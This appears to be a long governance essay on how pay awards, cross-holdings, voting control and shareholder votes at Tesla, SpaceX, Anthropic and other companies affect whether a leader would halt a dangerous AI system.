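Economists have studied a milder version of this situation, called common ownership, in which the same investment funds own shares in several competing companies. In theory, it softens competition. Suppose A could take $30 billion of value from B by rushing out a new model. A leader who owned 20% of A and none of B would gain $6 billion. The leader in the example would also gain $6 billion on A but would lose $12 billion on B, so she would have no reason to rush.

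The best-known evidence comes from airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, compared changes in ownership with changes in ticket prices on individual American routes, and found that prices rose where common ownership increased. The link remained when they used only the ownership changes caused by a merger of two large asset managers. The asset managers presumably did not merge because of fares on particular routes, so this result is stronger evidence than a simple correlation.

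Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone dispute the result. They concluded that common ownership has no anticompetitive effect in the airline industry and that policymakers should not rely on the earlier finding. Azar and colleagues published a reply defending it. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* links higher fares to shared owners within the airline industry, but lower fares to owners who also hold companies in other industries. Common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, was also associated with lower fares. These three own large stakes in most big American technology companies, so the airline evidence gives little reason to expect that their shared holdings will slow the AI race.

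The theory might fit a founder better than a fund. A fund's interest in softer competition affects fares only if it influences the managers who set them, perhaps through their pay, whereas a founder who runs both companies can act on his own interest directly. But this would only give him less reason to have his own companies race each other, and Musk's holdings do not make Google or OpenAI any less of a threat to him.

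### Musk's stakes in Tesla and SpaceX

Musk's actual stakes are very close to those in the example. *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) puts his stake in Tesla at around 22%, and Fortune (2026) puts his stake in SpaceX, which now includes xAI, at 42%. If a halt cost Tesla $100 billion, SpaceX would have to gain more than $52 billion for the total value of his shares to rise.

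If Tesla suspended an AI product, SpaceX would be unlikely to gain the customers. A factory that had wanted Optimus robots would not buy a Grok subscription instead, and many robotaxi passengers would probably switch to Waymo. Tesla and SpaceX compete more directly for engineers, chips and Musk's attention, and value could pass from one company to the other through these. Tesla shareholders have sued because they believe this has already happened.

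In June 2024 the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters pension fund and two other investors sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. They alleged that Musk hired Tesla employees for xAI, diverted microchips from Tesla to xAI and the social network X, and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's technology, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's summary of the complaint in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026). At least 11 employees left for xAI, according to National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion*. The investors also objected to Musk's threat to build AI outside Tesla, the electric-car site Electrek reported.

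Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024) quotes the complaint, which calls it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start a competing company with his board's evident approval and then divert talent and resources to it. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. Engineers are free to change jobs, and some might have left Tesla for another AI company even if xAI had not existed.

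If the investors are right, a halt at Tesla could benefit SpaceX more than the two companies' products suggest. Suspending Optimus would leave Tesla with idle AI engineers and chips that SpaceX, which Musk also runs, could use.

### Tesla's investment in xAI

Tesla could give its shareholders some protection by owning part of xAI. In November 2025 they voted on a proposal for the board to authorise such an investment. Tesla counted 1,059 million votes for, 916 million against and 473 million abstentions. The proposal won 54% of the votes for or against, but it failed with 43% because Tesla's bylaws generally treat abstentions as votes against. Holders of only 12 million shares abstained on Musk's pay award at the same meeting, so an unusually large number of investors seem to have had doubts about xAI without wanting to oppose the investment.

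The vote was advisory, and Tesla later invested $2 billion anyway. After SpaceX absorbed xAI, that investment became 18.99 million SpaceX shares, as Phillips (2026) reports in *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight*. Those shares are roughly 0.14% of SpaceX and would be worth about $2.6 billion at the $135 offering price. If a halt at Tesla made SpaceX $30 billion more valuable, Tesla's stake would gain about $43 million and Musk's about $12.6 billion. Tesla's investment is far too small to give its other shareholders the same interests as Musk.

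The two companies are also becoming partners. SpaceX's *S-1/A* describes two joint projects with Tesla: Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to do office work, and Terafab, a planned factory for AI chips. According to Electrek (2026), the companies have agreed only on a general framework for Terafab, and Tesla has no obligation to stay in the project.

When the two companies are partners, a halt at one can also hurt the other. If a halt cost Tesla $100 billion and SpaceX $10 billion, Musk would lose about $26 billion, more than if he owned no SpaceX shares. Special committees of both boards are studying a merger, which would leave one group of shareholders to bear both losses.

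### Other leaders

Of the leaders considered so far, only Musk is known to hold large personal stakes in two companies that develop advanced AI. Ellison comes closest, since he owns shares in Tesla and SpaceX as well as Oracle, and he was one of the Tesla directors whom the investors sued. But Oracle mainly rents out computing capacity, so it is more a supplier to AI developers than a rival.

Some leaders have a stake in a rival only through their company. Microsoft develops its own AI models and owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. If withdrawing its own models made OpenAI $30 billion more valuable, Microsoft would recover about $8 billion. Nadella would benefit only through his Microsoft shares, so his own gain would be small. Google has also invested in Anthropic, which gives Pichai a slight indirect interest in a competitor's success.

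### Which conflict rules reach a halt?

Companies usually write recusal rules for deals, like OpenAI's agreement with Helion. A halt at company A is not a deal with company B, even if B profits from it, so independent directors may have no contract to approve. A careful board could still treat the halt as a conflict and ask the leader to stay out of the decision, though this would be as awkward as asking Altman to do so.

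The corporate opportunity rule bars executives from taking for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to their company. Rhode Island's public pension fund relied on it in a separate suit, arguing that Musk should have offered the xAI opportunity to Tesla. The rule governs who may pursue a project and doesn't address whether anyone should. It could even help a halted project move elsewhere, because courts generally let an executive pursue an opportunity that the company has properly considered and turned down.

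SpaceX has largely given up this protection. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, write that its charter lets Musk keep business opportunities presented to SpaceX. They also warn that he could sell himself much of the company's assets at a favourable price. In principle, he could suspend an AI project at SpaceX, buy it cheaply and restart it at another company. Nothing suggests that he plans to, but the usual rule against it would be weak. *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* notes that the waiver is legal in both Texas and Delaware and also covers certain other directors.

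Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law, also bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions where their competing sales are small. Musk leads both Tesla and SpaceX, but their products overlap so little that the exceptions might well cover him. If they did not, he would have to give up his positions at one company. He could still keep his shares in both, so his financial stake in any decision to halt would stay the same.

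Shareholders who think a leader has broken these rules can sue, but suing has become harder. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas in June 2024, hours after the Cleveland fund filed its suit. In April 2026 the Delaware court dismissed that suit and two others because Tesla's shareholders had voted to send such cases to Texas. The investors appealed to Delaware's highest court in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026).

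Texas lets companies restrict derivative suits to investors who own at least 3% of the shares, and both Tesla and SpaceX have done so. At Tesla's October share price, a 3% stake was worth about $46 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) concludes that only Musk qualifies at Tesla. It is unclear whether the threshold would apply to the suits that began in Delaware. A proposal to remove the threshold won only a quarter of the votes cast for or against at Tesla's November 2025 meeting.

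Delaware has moved in the same direction. In February 2026 its highest court upheld a law that defines controlling shareholders more narrowly and strengthens the presumption that directors are independent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ruling Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Power Shift* (2026). A shareholder without a majority now generally needs at least a third of the votes to count as controlling. McCormick found that Musk controlled the decision on his 2018 award even though he held a smaller stake than that, and such a finding would be much harder to make today.

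Weak rules make it easier for a leader like Musk to halt work without fear of a lawsuit, but just as easy to move that work to another of his companies. Strong rules would not necessarily favour safety either, because they exist to protect shareholders. A's shareholders could sue over a halt that cost them $80 billion. If the leader instead kept a dangerous system running at A because B's products depended on it, A's shareholders could sue only if A was harmed, and anyone else the system injured would have to rely on other laws.

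## Pay awards as a route to voting control

The argument's third premise is that the leader controls the decision to halt and nobody else can readily force a halt. A chief executive can usually order one, but the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders elect the board. Shares carry votes, so a large stock award can change who would win a dispute over a halt, as well as how much money the chief executive would lose from it.

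Tesla's directors have said that votes were the main attraction of the 2025 award for Musk. In an interview that Tesla filed with the US securities regulator in September 2025, Denholm said the votes interested Musk more than the wealth did. The next month, Tesla's board wrote in a letter that he most values "meaningful voting influence".

### The 25% aim

Musk wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes and assurance that the company would pay him for his past work under the 2018 award, according to Meridian (2025). The board formed a special committee in January 2025 to address both concerns.

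Musk explained his demand for voting power on an earnings call in October 2025, shortly before shareholders voted on the new award. He asked whether, if he built "this enormous robot army", he could "just be ousted at some point in the future" (quoted in Kirkham 2026, *Musk's pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*).

Musk may fear that someone more reckless would take over the robots. But a board might also need to remove a chief executive who refused to suspend a dangerous product, and the same votes would protect him from being removed.

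### From 20% to 29%

Musk would have about 29% of Tesla's votes if he earned all twelve tranches, according to board documents that Kirkham cites. That figure and the October 2026 share count imply that he has about 723 million shares apart from the award, or roughly 20% of the votes. Using Dow's estimate of around 22% instead would raise each percentage in the table's third column by about 1.5 percentage points.

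The 20% seems to include the 304 million shares from his 2018 award, without which he would have about 13%. If so, the Delaware Supreme Court gave him nearly as many votes by restoring that award as he could get from the entire new one.

The last column of the table shows how much support Musk would need from other voters to win a contested vote, such as an election of directors, if the holders of 80% of the other shares voted.

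| Tranches earned | Tesla's market value | Musk's share of the votes | Support needed from other voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.53 trillion (October 2026) | 20.5% | 34% |
| 1 | $2.0 trillion | 21.3% | 33% |
| 2 | $2.5 trillion | 22.0% | 32% |
| 4 | $3.5 trillion | 23.5% | 31% |
| 6 | $4.5 trillion | 25.0% | 29% |
| 8 | $5.5 trillion | 26.4% | 28% |
| 10 | $6.5 trillion | 27.7% | 26% |
| 12 | $8.5 trillion | 29.0% | 24% |

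Musk would reach 25% of the vote with the sixth tranche, by which point Tesla would be worth nearly three times its October value. Each tranche adds less than one percentage point, so losing one to a halt would hardly change his influence. But if a halt kept Tesla below $2.0 trillion until the award expired, he would miss out on all eight and a half points.

He would also have to keep every share to hold 29%. When the shares vest, he will owe Tesla the offset and probably owe income tax. If he reached the top milestone and gave up shares to pay both, with tax at today's highest federal rate of 37%, he would end up with about 25%. But the award allows him to pay by borrowing against his Tesla shares, which would let him keep the votes.

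### Votes before ownership

Musk already holds the award shares he has not yet earned, and they carry votes. Under a separate voting agreement, he assigns those votes to Tesla's corporate secretary, who must cast them in the same proportions as all the other votes. If 70% of the other votes favour a proposal, the secretary casts 70% of the unearned shares' votes for it. Musk's ordinary shares count among the other votes, but the unearned shares cannot change the result when a simple majority of votes cast decides the matter.

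The unearned shares always take part in votes, so they could make a difference if a rule required support from a fraction of all shares, including those whose owners do not vote. Tesla requires supermajorities for some changes. A proposal to abolish those requirements failed in November 2025, although 58% of the votes for or against supported it.

Neither Musk nor the board can change the voting agreement without the other. Once he earns a tranche, though, he votes those shares himself, even if they will not vest for years.

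He could use those votes to help protect the shares, by opposing directors who seemed likely to dismiss him for defying an order to halt. If dismissed, he would forfeit every unvested tranche.

### The merger that would have skipped the milestones

A merger between Tesla and SpaceX would have given Musk far more than 25% of the votes, even if Tesla had delivered no robots. *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (Moon, 2026) reports that both companies' boards had formed special committees to discuss one by October 2026, though Musk said it was not certain.

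Each Tesla share has one vote, while many of Musk's SpaceX shares have ten. Kirkham cites an estimate by Barclays analysts that if SpaceX bought Tesla at the companies' current sizes, Musk would own about 37% of the combined company and have 56% of its votes.

He would probably have given up most or all of the 2025 award in return. Tesla was worth about $1.6 trillion in early November, well below the $2.0 trillion takeover price that would have earned him the first tranche. Six pay experts told Kirkham that a price high enough to earn him several tranches was unlikely. SpaceX's board could have made up for the loss by changing his pay after the merger.

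The companies ended the talks on December 7, 2026. ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026) reports that they could not agree on price and other terms. Both companies dissolved their committees, and SpaceX said it would continue with its own strategy. Musk's milestones and the limits on his voting power at Tesla therefore remain in place.

Musk owns an estimated 42% of SpaceX and 22% of Tesla, so if SpaceX had bought Tesla, he would have gained about $2 billion for every $10 billion the price fell below fair value. The failure of the talks is modest evidence that directors at his companies can refuse a deal, but it is unclear how much he wanted this one. Refusing a merger is also easier than ordering a chief executive to stop selling a product he believes in.

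### Control at SpaceX and Anthropic

Musk can already vote all 1.3 billion shares in his two SpaceX awards, though he cannot sell any until the Mars colony or the space data centres exist. Kirkham reports that these votes brought his share of the vote to 85% before the company went public. Charles Elson, the professor whose brief McCormick had found persuasive, told Kirkham that the package was "a distraction from the real story, which is complete control".

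But he would probably have had control without the awards. SpaceX has about 13 billion shares. If Musk owns 42% of them and the other shares have one vote each, those shares carry about 7.6 billion votes. If that is 15% of the total, there are about 51 billion votes in all. At ten votes each, the award shares would account for 13 billion of these. Without them, Musk would still have had about 80% of the votes.

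A halt at Tesla could prevent Musk from earning more votes through his stock award, but other shareholders can still outvote him. A halt at SpaceX would not take away the votes he already has, so wanting control gives him little reason to avoid one. But if he refused to halt, other shareholders could not replace the directors who let him continue.

Anthropic's founders obtained their votes without a pay award. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new shares cannot dilute those votes and that founders can keep their voting power even if they give away 98% of their ordinary shares. The founders therefore need not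 reach a milestone or keep the share price high to stay in control.

Control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. But once a company has listed, stock exchange rules generally prevent it from reducing existing shareholders' voting rights by creating a class with more votes. Tesla's board therefore had fewer options than Anthropic's, which partly explains why it offered Musk votes through his pay.

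The founders' votes still do not give them a majority on Anthropic's board. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. One of those four seats needs an additional approval.

| Company | Leaders' share of general votes | Source of the votes | Who can elect most directors |
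|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2026 | about 20% | ordinary shares | shareholders together |
| Tesla, if Musk earns the full award | about 29% | ordinary shares, including the award | shareholders together |
| SpaceX, before listing | 85% | mostly ten-vote shares | Musk |
| SpaceX and Tesla, if they had merged | about 56% | mostly ten-vote shares | Musk |
| Anthropic | at least 50.1%, held jointly by seven founders | one share with no economic value | the trust |

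On paper, Anthropic's arrangement stops investors from blocking a halt and lets the trust force one. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but have no general vote. The trust's power is weaker in practice, because founders and employees can together overrule it. One of its four board seats was also empty in October 2026, and loops notes that the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. He could have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had wanted a halt and the other three had not.

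The founders might also disagree about a costly halt. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. In a shareholder vote on the halt, the investors whose influence the founders had meant to limit would then decide the outcome.

### The case for giving a leader control

A leader with a majority of the votes can order a halt that most investors oppose. If a company withdrew its best model for a year and its shares halved, an investment fund could buy shares cheaply and campaign for new directors who would put the model back on sale. A rival could also try to buy the whole company. Neither could succeed against a founder with most of the votes.

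The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' extra votes were similarly meant to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. This should make it easier for the directors to defend a halt in court.

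Low's study gives this argument some support. When companies gained protection from takeovers, chief executives with little financial reason to take risks became more cautious. But Low studied financial risk, and her result suggests that job security encourages caution mainly when pay does not reward risk-taking. Musk's Tesla award would give him more security while also rewarding him for growth.

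### The case against

Voting control also protects a leader who refuses to halt. If Musk kept a dangerous version of Grok on sale, SpaceX investors with 15% of the votes could complain or sell their shares, but they could not replace the board. Only a court or a government could force him to stop.

Investors would not always oppose a halt. A large fund that owns part of nearly every company has more reason than a founder to worry about damage outside the AI company. In the model of a $1 trillion company, a fund with 1% of the shares would lose a net $2.5 billion on that stake from a halt. If the fund also owned 1% of every other company, and half of the disaster's $16 trillion in harm fell on those companies, removing a 5% chance of that harm would be worth $4 billion to the fund, so it would gain overall from the halt. A selfish founder with 10% of the AI company and no other investments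 would lose $25 billion. Taking votes away from the fund would therefore reduce the influence of an owner with a financial reason to halt.

### When control helps

Whether control makes a necessary halt more likely depends on the leader and on everyone else. Let *q* be the probability that the leader wants the halt, *b* the probability that investors would block a leader who wanted it, and *f* the probability that somebody would force a leader who did not. With complete control, the probability of a halt is *q*. Without it, the probability is

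*q* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*) × *f*

Suppose *b* is 30% and *f* is 20%. Control then makes a halt more likely whenever *q*, the probability that the leader wants one, is above 40%. If *q* is 60%, control raises the probability of a halt from 50% to 60%. If *q* is 30%, control lowers it from 35% to 30%.

Pay matters here because it can change *q*. If a stock award reduced a leader's willingness to halt from 60% to 30%, voting control that would have helped would instead do harm. Giving a leader both a large reward for growth and the votes to resist removal is therefore worse than either alone would suggest.

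Defenders of founder control could reply that outsiders hardly ever force a company to stop, so *f* is close to zero. If *f* were 5%, control would help whenever the leader was more than about 14% likely to want the halt. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but took him back within days. Shareholders are usually slower than a board. The directors Tesla elected in November 2025 have three-year terms, so replacing a majority through ordinary elections would probably take at least two annual meetings.

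But the same delays make it hard for investors to block a halt. A chief executive could suspend a product for three months and restart it before shareholders could vote on any directors. Voting control would help a chief executive most with a halt of a year or more, which would give investors time to organise against it.

Even if founders control the vote, their company needs cash to keep a system halted. Zinner reports that Anthropic had $70.7 billion of commitments, mostly for computing, due in the year after September 2026. Its listing and the private share sale alongside it raised about $117 billion after costs, so it could pay its bills for a year even with few sales. A company with less cash might have to restart a system to satisfy its suppliers.

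A leader's willingness to halt can also change much faster than the distribution of votes. Anthropic's founders hold their special share through a company, and they keep it until the number of founders in that company has been below three for 90 days. If shareholders had given Musk a majority of the votes because of his early caution about AI and humanoid robots, they could not have taken it back when he changed his mind.

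## Shareholder votes and proxy advisers

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders had the chance to reject Musk's award before it took effect. If shareholders reliably reject pay that discourages a halt, these awards are less worrying than their terms suggest. Whether they do depends on what a vote can stop and what shareholders consider when they vote.

### Advisory and binding votes

Large American companies must let shareholders vote at least once every three years on whether they approve of top executives' pay. This say-on-pay vote is only advisory. A board that loses may be embarrassed, and its members may lose support at the next election, but every award stays in force.

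Some shareholder votes on pay are binding, including the vote that stock exchanges generally require on any plan that pays executives in shares. The plan sets a maximum number of shares, and the board can then make individual awards from it without another vote. Rejecting a plan stops the company from issuing more shares under it but does not affect earlier awards.

Tesla held both kinds of vote in November 2025. A Nasdaq rule required a vote on Musk's award, and a defeat would have cancelled the award. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025) explains that Texas law did not require this vote if informed directors with no personal interest had approved the award in good faith.

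Boards can work around binding votes. In August 2025, Tesla gave Musk a stopgap award of 96 million shares without a new vote, because the shares came from a plan that shareholders had already approved. The award used up most of the shares left for other employees. Tesla then asked shareholders to approve 60 million more shares for staff and, in the same proposal, 208 million for Musk in case the courts did not restore his 2018 award. Shareholders could not reject Musk's shares without also rejecting the employees'. Glass Lewis called this a dilemma "of the Company's own making", but 79% of the votes for or against were in favour.

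SpaceX avoided the problem by granting Musk both of his awards while it was still a private company, when no exchange rule applied.

A binding vote also happens only once. Tesla's shareholders approved an award that runs until 2035 without knowing what the company's AI systems would be able to do by then. If they came to regret the robot target in 2030, they could vote against executive pay in the next advisory vote, but the target would remain. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest proxy adviser, warned that the award would make it harder for Tesla's board to adjust Musk's pay in later years, Electrek reported.

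### How Tesla's shareholders voted

Shareholders cast 1,892 million votes for the award and 565 million against, with 12 million abstentions. The award won 77% of the votes for or against.

Musk could vote on his own award. Glass Lewis put his stake at about 509 million shares, or 15.32% of Tesla's 3.325 billion. That figure included the 96 million unvested stopgap shares, which he later gave up. If he voted all 509 million in favour, 71% of the other votes supported the award.

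*Tesla's Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid* (Ervine, 2025) repeats a lower estimate of 66.9% with insiders' votes excluded. That estimate implies removing about 726 million votes, so it probably counts options from the 2018 award that Musk had not yet exercised and could not vote. The 71% estimate is likely more accurate.

The table gives Tesla's results for several proposals. The last column assumes that Musk followed the board's advice with every share.

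| Proposal | Board's advice | Support | Estimated support without Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the 2025 award | for | 77% | 71% |
| Say-on-pay (advisory) | for | 79% | 73% |
| Re-elect Ira Ehrenpreis, head of the pay committee | for | 65% | 56% |
| Elect every director annually | against | 54% | 69% |
| Remove the 3% threshold for lawsuits | against | 25% | 32% |
| Study sustainability metrics in executive pay | against | 9% | 11% |

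The award would have passed without Musk's votes, but they made it much harder to defeat. Opponents needed 63% of the other votes, counting abstentions, and got 29%. In a 2023 survey by Glass Lewis, nearly three quarters of investors thought an executive with a large stake should not vote on their own award.

Shareholder support for Musk's stock awards, excluding his own shares, has hardly changed. It was 73% for the 2018 award and about 72% when Tesla put that award to a second vote in 2024. Yet Tesla's first estimate of the new award's accounting value was more than 33 times its estimate for the 2018 award.

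VnExpress' *Elon Musk's $1T Tesla pay plan wins shareholder approval* quotes Jessica Strine, who runs a firm that advises companies on their shareholders. She thought the majority, excluding Musk's own votes, was small enough that a typical company's board would review its chief executive's pay. She did not expect Tesla's board to do so.

Tesla's shareholders do not always vote as the board recommends, however. A majority supported electing every director annually, despite the board's opposition. If Tesla adopts this change, investors could replace a majority of directors at a single meeting, which would make it easier to force a halt. The investors who signed a letter against the award complained that Tesla had ignored earlier votes for the same change.

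### Why the advisers and pension funds objected

Proxy advisers recommend how investors should vote at thousands of shareholder meetings. The two main firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, opposed both Musk's 2018 award and the new one.

ISS objected to the size and design of the award. *Tesla shareholders should reject Musk’s $1 trillion pay package, ISS advises* (Carlson and Hull, 2025) reports that one of the award's main purposes was to keep Musk's attention on Tesla, but that nothing in it required him to spend his time there.

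Glass Lewis's chief objection was dilution, the reduction in other shareholders' percentage stakes when a company issues new shares. The award's shares would make up 11.3% of Tesla once the company had issued them all. Glass Lewis also compared Tesla's $87.75 billion accounting estimate for the award with the combined $9.0 billion in total pay that 469 other large American companies granted their chief executives for 2024.

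Glass Lewis thought the early targets were too easy to justify the size of Musk's award. It calculated that Tesla could reach the first market-value milestone with shareholder returns of only 6.9% a year over ten years, while eight of the largest American companies had averaged about 31% over the previous decade. It also worried about Tesla's dependence on Musk and saw no reason to pay him billions for helping to plan his succession.

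Pension funds gave similar reasons:

- Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held 1.12% of Tesla, cited the award's total size, dilution and the company's reliance on one person, according to Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs it.
- CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, said the award was far larger than pay at comparable companies and would concentrate power in a single shareholder, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s $1 Trillion Pay Package Opposed by Tesla Investor Calpers* (2025).
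- New York City's pension funds joined unions and several state treasurers in signing SOC Investment Group's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025), the letter against the award. It criticised vague product targets, the board's freedom to interpret them, and the directors' close ties to Musk.

### Why other investors said yes

Tesla campaigned hard for the award. Ervine describes advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, X, Google and the streaming service Paramount+.

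Supporters mainly argued that Musk would be paid only if other shareholders did very well. Robert Miller, a law professor at George Mason University, reasoned that if Musk added about $7 trillion to Tesla's value and received $1 trillion, he would keep about 14% of the gain. "I'd pay a guy $14 if he delivered $100 in value for me," he wrote, in a comment that Tesla collected in its *Third-Party Commentary*. The investment firm Baron Capital thought it unlikely that anyone else could reach the targets. Florida's state pension manager praised the award's measurable milestones and its plans for succession.

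Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, dismissed the worry about dilution because Musk would get no shares until Tesla's price rose substantially. That is a good reply if the growth depends on the award, but a weaker one if Musk's existing stake would have led him to do the same work anyway.

Denholm's warning that Tesla might lose Musk may also have won votes from investors who disliked the award. A shareholder who thought the award far too large might still have voted for it to avoid a plunge in the share price.

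### Did anyone object on AI safety grounds?

ISS, Glass Lewis, Norway's fund, CalPERS and the letter's signatories all gave reasons for their positions, but none said that the award might make Musk slower to stop a dangerous AI system.

Glass Lewis came closest to raising the concern that the award could make Musk less willing to halt. It warned that product targets could create "potentially perverse incentives" without a financial target alongside them. But it seems to have worried that Tesla might chase volume at the expense of profit, since it was reassured by the market-value milestones, which should be harder to reach if Tesla's finances suffer. Those milestones would also make a halt expensive for Musk.

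The same Glass Lewis document discusses AI's ethical problems at length, including bias, lost jobs and false statements about real people, but it does so under the proposal to invest in xAI, not under the award. Ervine mentions press reports of concern that the award encourages outsized risks in building autonomous vehicles. This is a safety objection of sorts, but she does not attribute it to any particular investor.

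Some of the changes critics wanted could have made a halt less attractive. In its letter, SOC Investment Group complained that Musk could meet the subscription target without Tesla's cars ever driving unsupervised, and that Tesla had progressed more slowly than Waymo. If the board had responded by requiring fully driverless cars, Musk would have lost more by suspending them. Investors who want value for money tend to ask for harder targets, and a harder AI target gives an executive more reason to keep the AI running.

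Tesla's side made the clearest AI safety argument in the campaign. In an interview reproduced in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), Denholm said Musk wanted enough votes "so that bad things can't happen with the AI". Shareholders who trusted Musk's judgement on AI could therefore see the award as a safety measure.

The vote on sustainability metrics also suggests that most investors want executive pay to reward little besides financial results. The proposal was only for Tesla to adopt targets and report on whether it could include such metrics in senior executives' pay. It won 9% of the votes cast for or against. Glass Lewis and Norway's fund opposed it, even though both had opposed Musk's award. The proposal was not about AI, so investors might treat a well-written proposal on AI safety differently, but the result gives little reason to expect a majority for one.

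### Weaker votes at other AI companies

At Tesla each share has one vote, so investors who dislike an award have a chance of defeating it. Meta and Alphabet have dual-class shares, which give their founders extra votes. Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes. If he supported the company's executive pay and holders of 80% of the remaining votes opposed it, the pay would still receive about 69% support. A reader who saw only the total might think most investors were satisfied.

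Meta holds its say-on-pay vote, an advisory shareholder vote on executive pay, every three years. The last was in 2025, so there was none in 2026, when Meta granted its executives options with share-price targets. On the current schedule, the next vote will be in 2028, the same year as the deadline for those targets.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, so they could approve Pichai's pay even if every other shareholder opposed it. An advisory vote can still embarrass Alphabet, but only if people look at how the other shareholders voted, not just the total.

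Musk could win a vote on his own pay at SpaceX, and Anthropic's founders could win one on theirs if they all agreed. Microsoft and Nvidia have one vote per share and no controlling shareholder, so a say-on-pay result at either company is a much better guide to what investors think.

### Advisers under pressure

Musk told investors in October 2025 that he feared bad advice from ISS and Glass Lewis could get him ousted from Tesla. He called the firms "corporate terrorists" and complained that many index funds simply follow them. Manifest reports that Tesla urged shareholders to "take back your vote from proxy advisors".

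Proxy advisers were already losing influence. In October 2025 Glass Lewis said that by 2027 it would stop issuing a single standard recommendation on each vote, and it plans to offer advice suited to different clients' priorities instead. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using outside advisers for votes at American companies and rely on an in-house AI tool. The business held about 1% of Tesla at the time of the award vote.

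In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Securities and Exchange Commission to review its rules on proxy advisers and the Federal Trade Commission to look for anticompetitive conduct by them. The order accused the two main firms of putting political aims, such as diversity and environmental goals, ahead of investors' returns. An adviser that opposed an award because it endangered the public might face the same accusation. It would be safer arguing that a disaster could ruin the company, but that argument leaves out most of the harm to others.

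Under Glass Lewis's new approach, investors who care about AI safety, such as a pension fund, could ask for advice on whether an award would penalise an executive for a halt. Neither firm's published reasons addressed this in Tesla's case. But funds would have to ask for the advice, and those that objected to Musk's award showed no sign of wanting it.

### Who can still sue?

Shareholders who lose a vote can sometimes challenge an award in court. Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he sued over Musk's 2018 award, and his case kept the award in doubt for more than seven years.

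Tesla's 3% threshold would prevent him from bringing such a suit alone today. Even CalPERS would need more than 20 times the shares it owned in October 2025. SOC Investment Group wrote that only Musk, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street could sue alone. Bloomberg Law counted only Musk, perhaps because the three asset managers spread their holdings across many funds.

Glass Lewis and Norway's sovereign wealth fund both supported the failed proposal to remove the threshold. Even excluding Musk's votes, the proposal would have won only about a third of the vote.

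The threshold protects Tesla from investors who sue over trivial complaints in the hope of a settlement. It also protects the directors who approved the 2025 award, since Meridian Compensation Partners notes that Texas law would govern any derivative suit over it. An index fund manager that met the threshold might be reluctant to start a long public lawsuit against a company whose shares its funds have to hold.

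### Powerful advisers or unchecked founders?

Critics of the advisers object that two firms with no money at stake influence votes at thousands of companies. Carlson and Hull report that Tesla replied to ISS that it is easy to tell others how to vote "when they have nothing on the line". In Chief Investment Officer's *Proxy Advisers Rally Investors Against Musk Pay Package at Tesla*, Denholm pointed out that Tesla's value had risen about 20-fold since 2018, after an award that both firms had told shareholders to reject.

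The advisers make mistakes. Glass Lewis wrote that Musk could realise "well in the $100 billion range" from the first tranche alone. At the $2.0 trillion market value needed to earn it, the tranche is worth no more than about $20 billion, even before the offset.

The Tesla vote is poor evidence that proxy advisers are too powerful. At most 29% of the votes outside Musk's control followed their advice, and some of the investors who cast those votes, such as Norway's fund, published their own reasons. A January commentary in Fortune (2026) celebrated the result as an "unmistakable rejection" of both firms, and if that is right, their advice is unlikely to have been the threat Musk described.

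Advisers may have more influence over director elections. Glass Lewis supported only one of the three candidates, Gebbia, who won 87% of the votes cast for or against, compared with 78% for Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and 65% for Ehrenpreis. But the other two had been more involved in setting Musk's pay, so some investors would probably have opposed them even without the advice.

The evidence better supports the opposite complaint, that founders face too little scrutiny. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together held about 17% of Tesla, slightly more than the share Musk could vote. Even if all three had supported the award and then switched to opposing it, it would still have passed with about 54% of the vote.

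More of the usual scrutiny would not necessarily make a halt more likely. Stronger advisers might have won Tesla's shareholders a smaller award with harder targets. Musk would then lose less by halting, but harder AI targets could give him a stronger reason not to. A fund that owns shares in nearly every company also has a financial reason to ask about harm outside Tesla, but in 2025 the funds that explained their opposition focused mainly on the award's size, dilution and Tesla's dependence on Musk.

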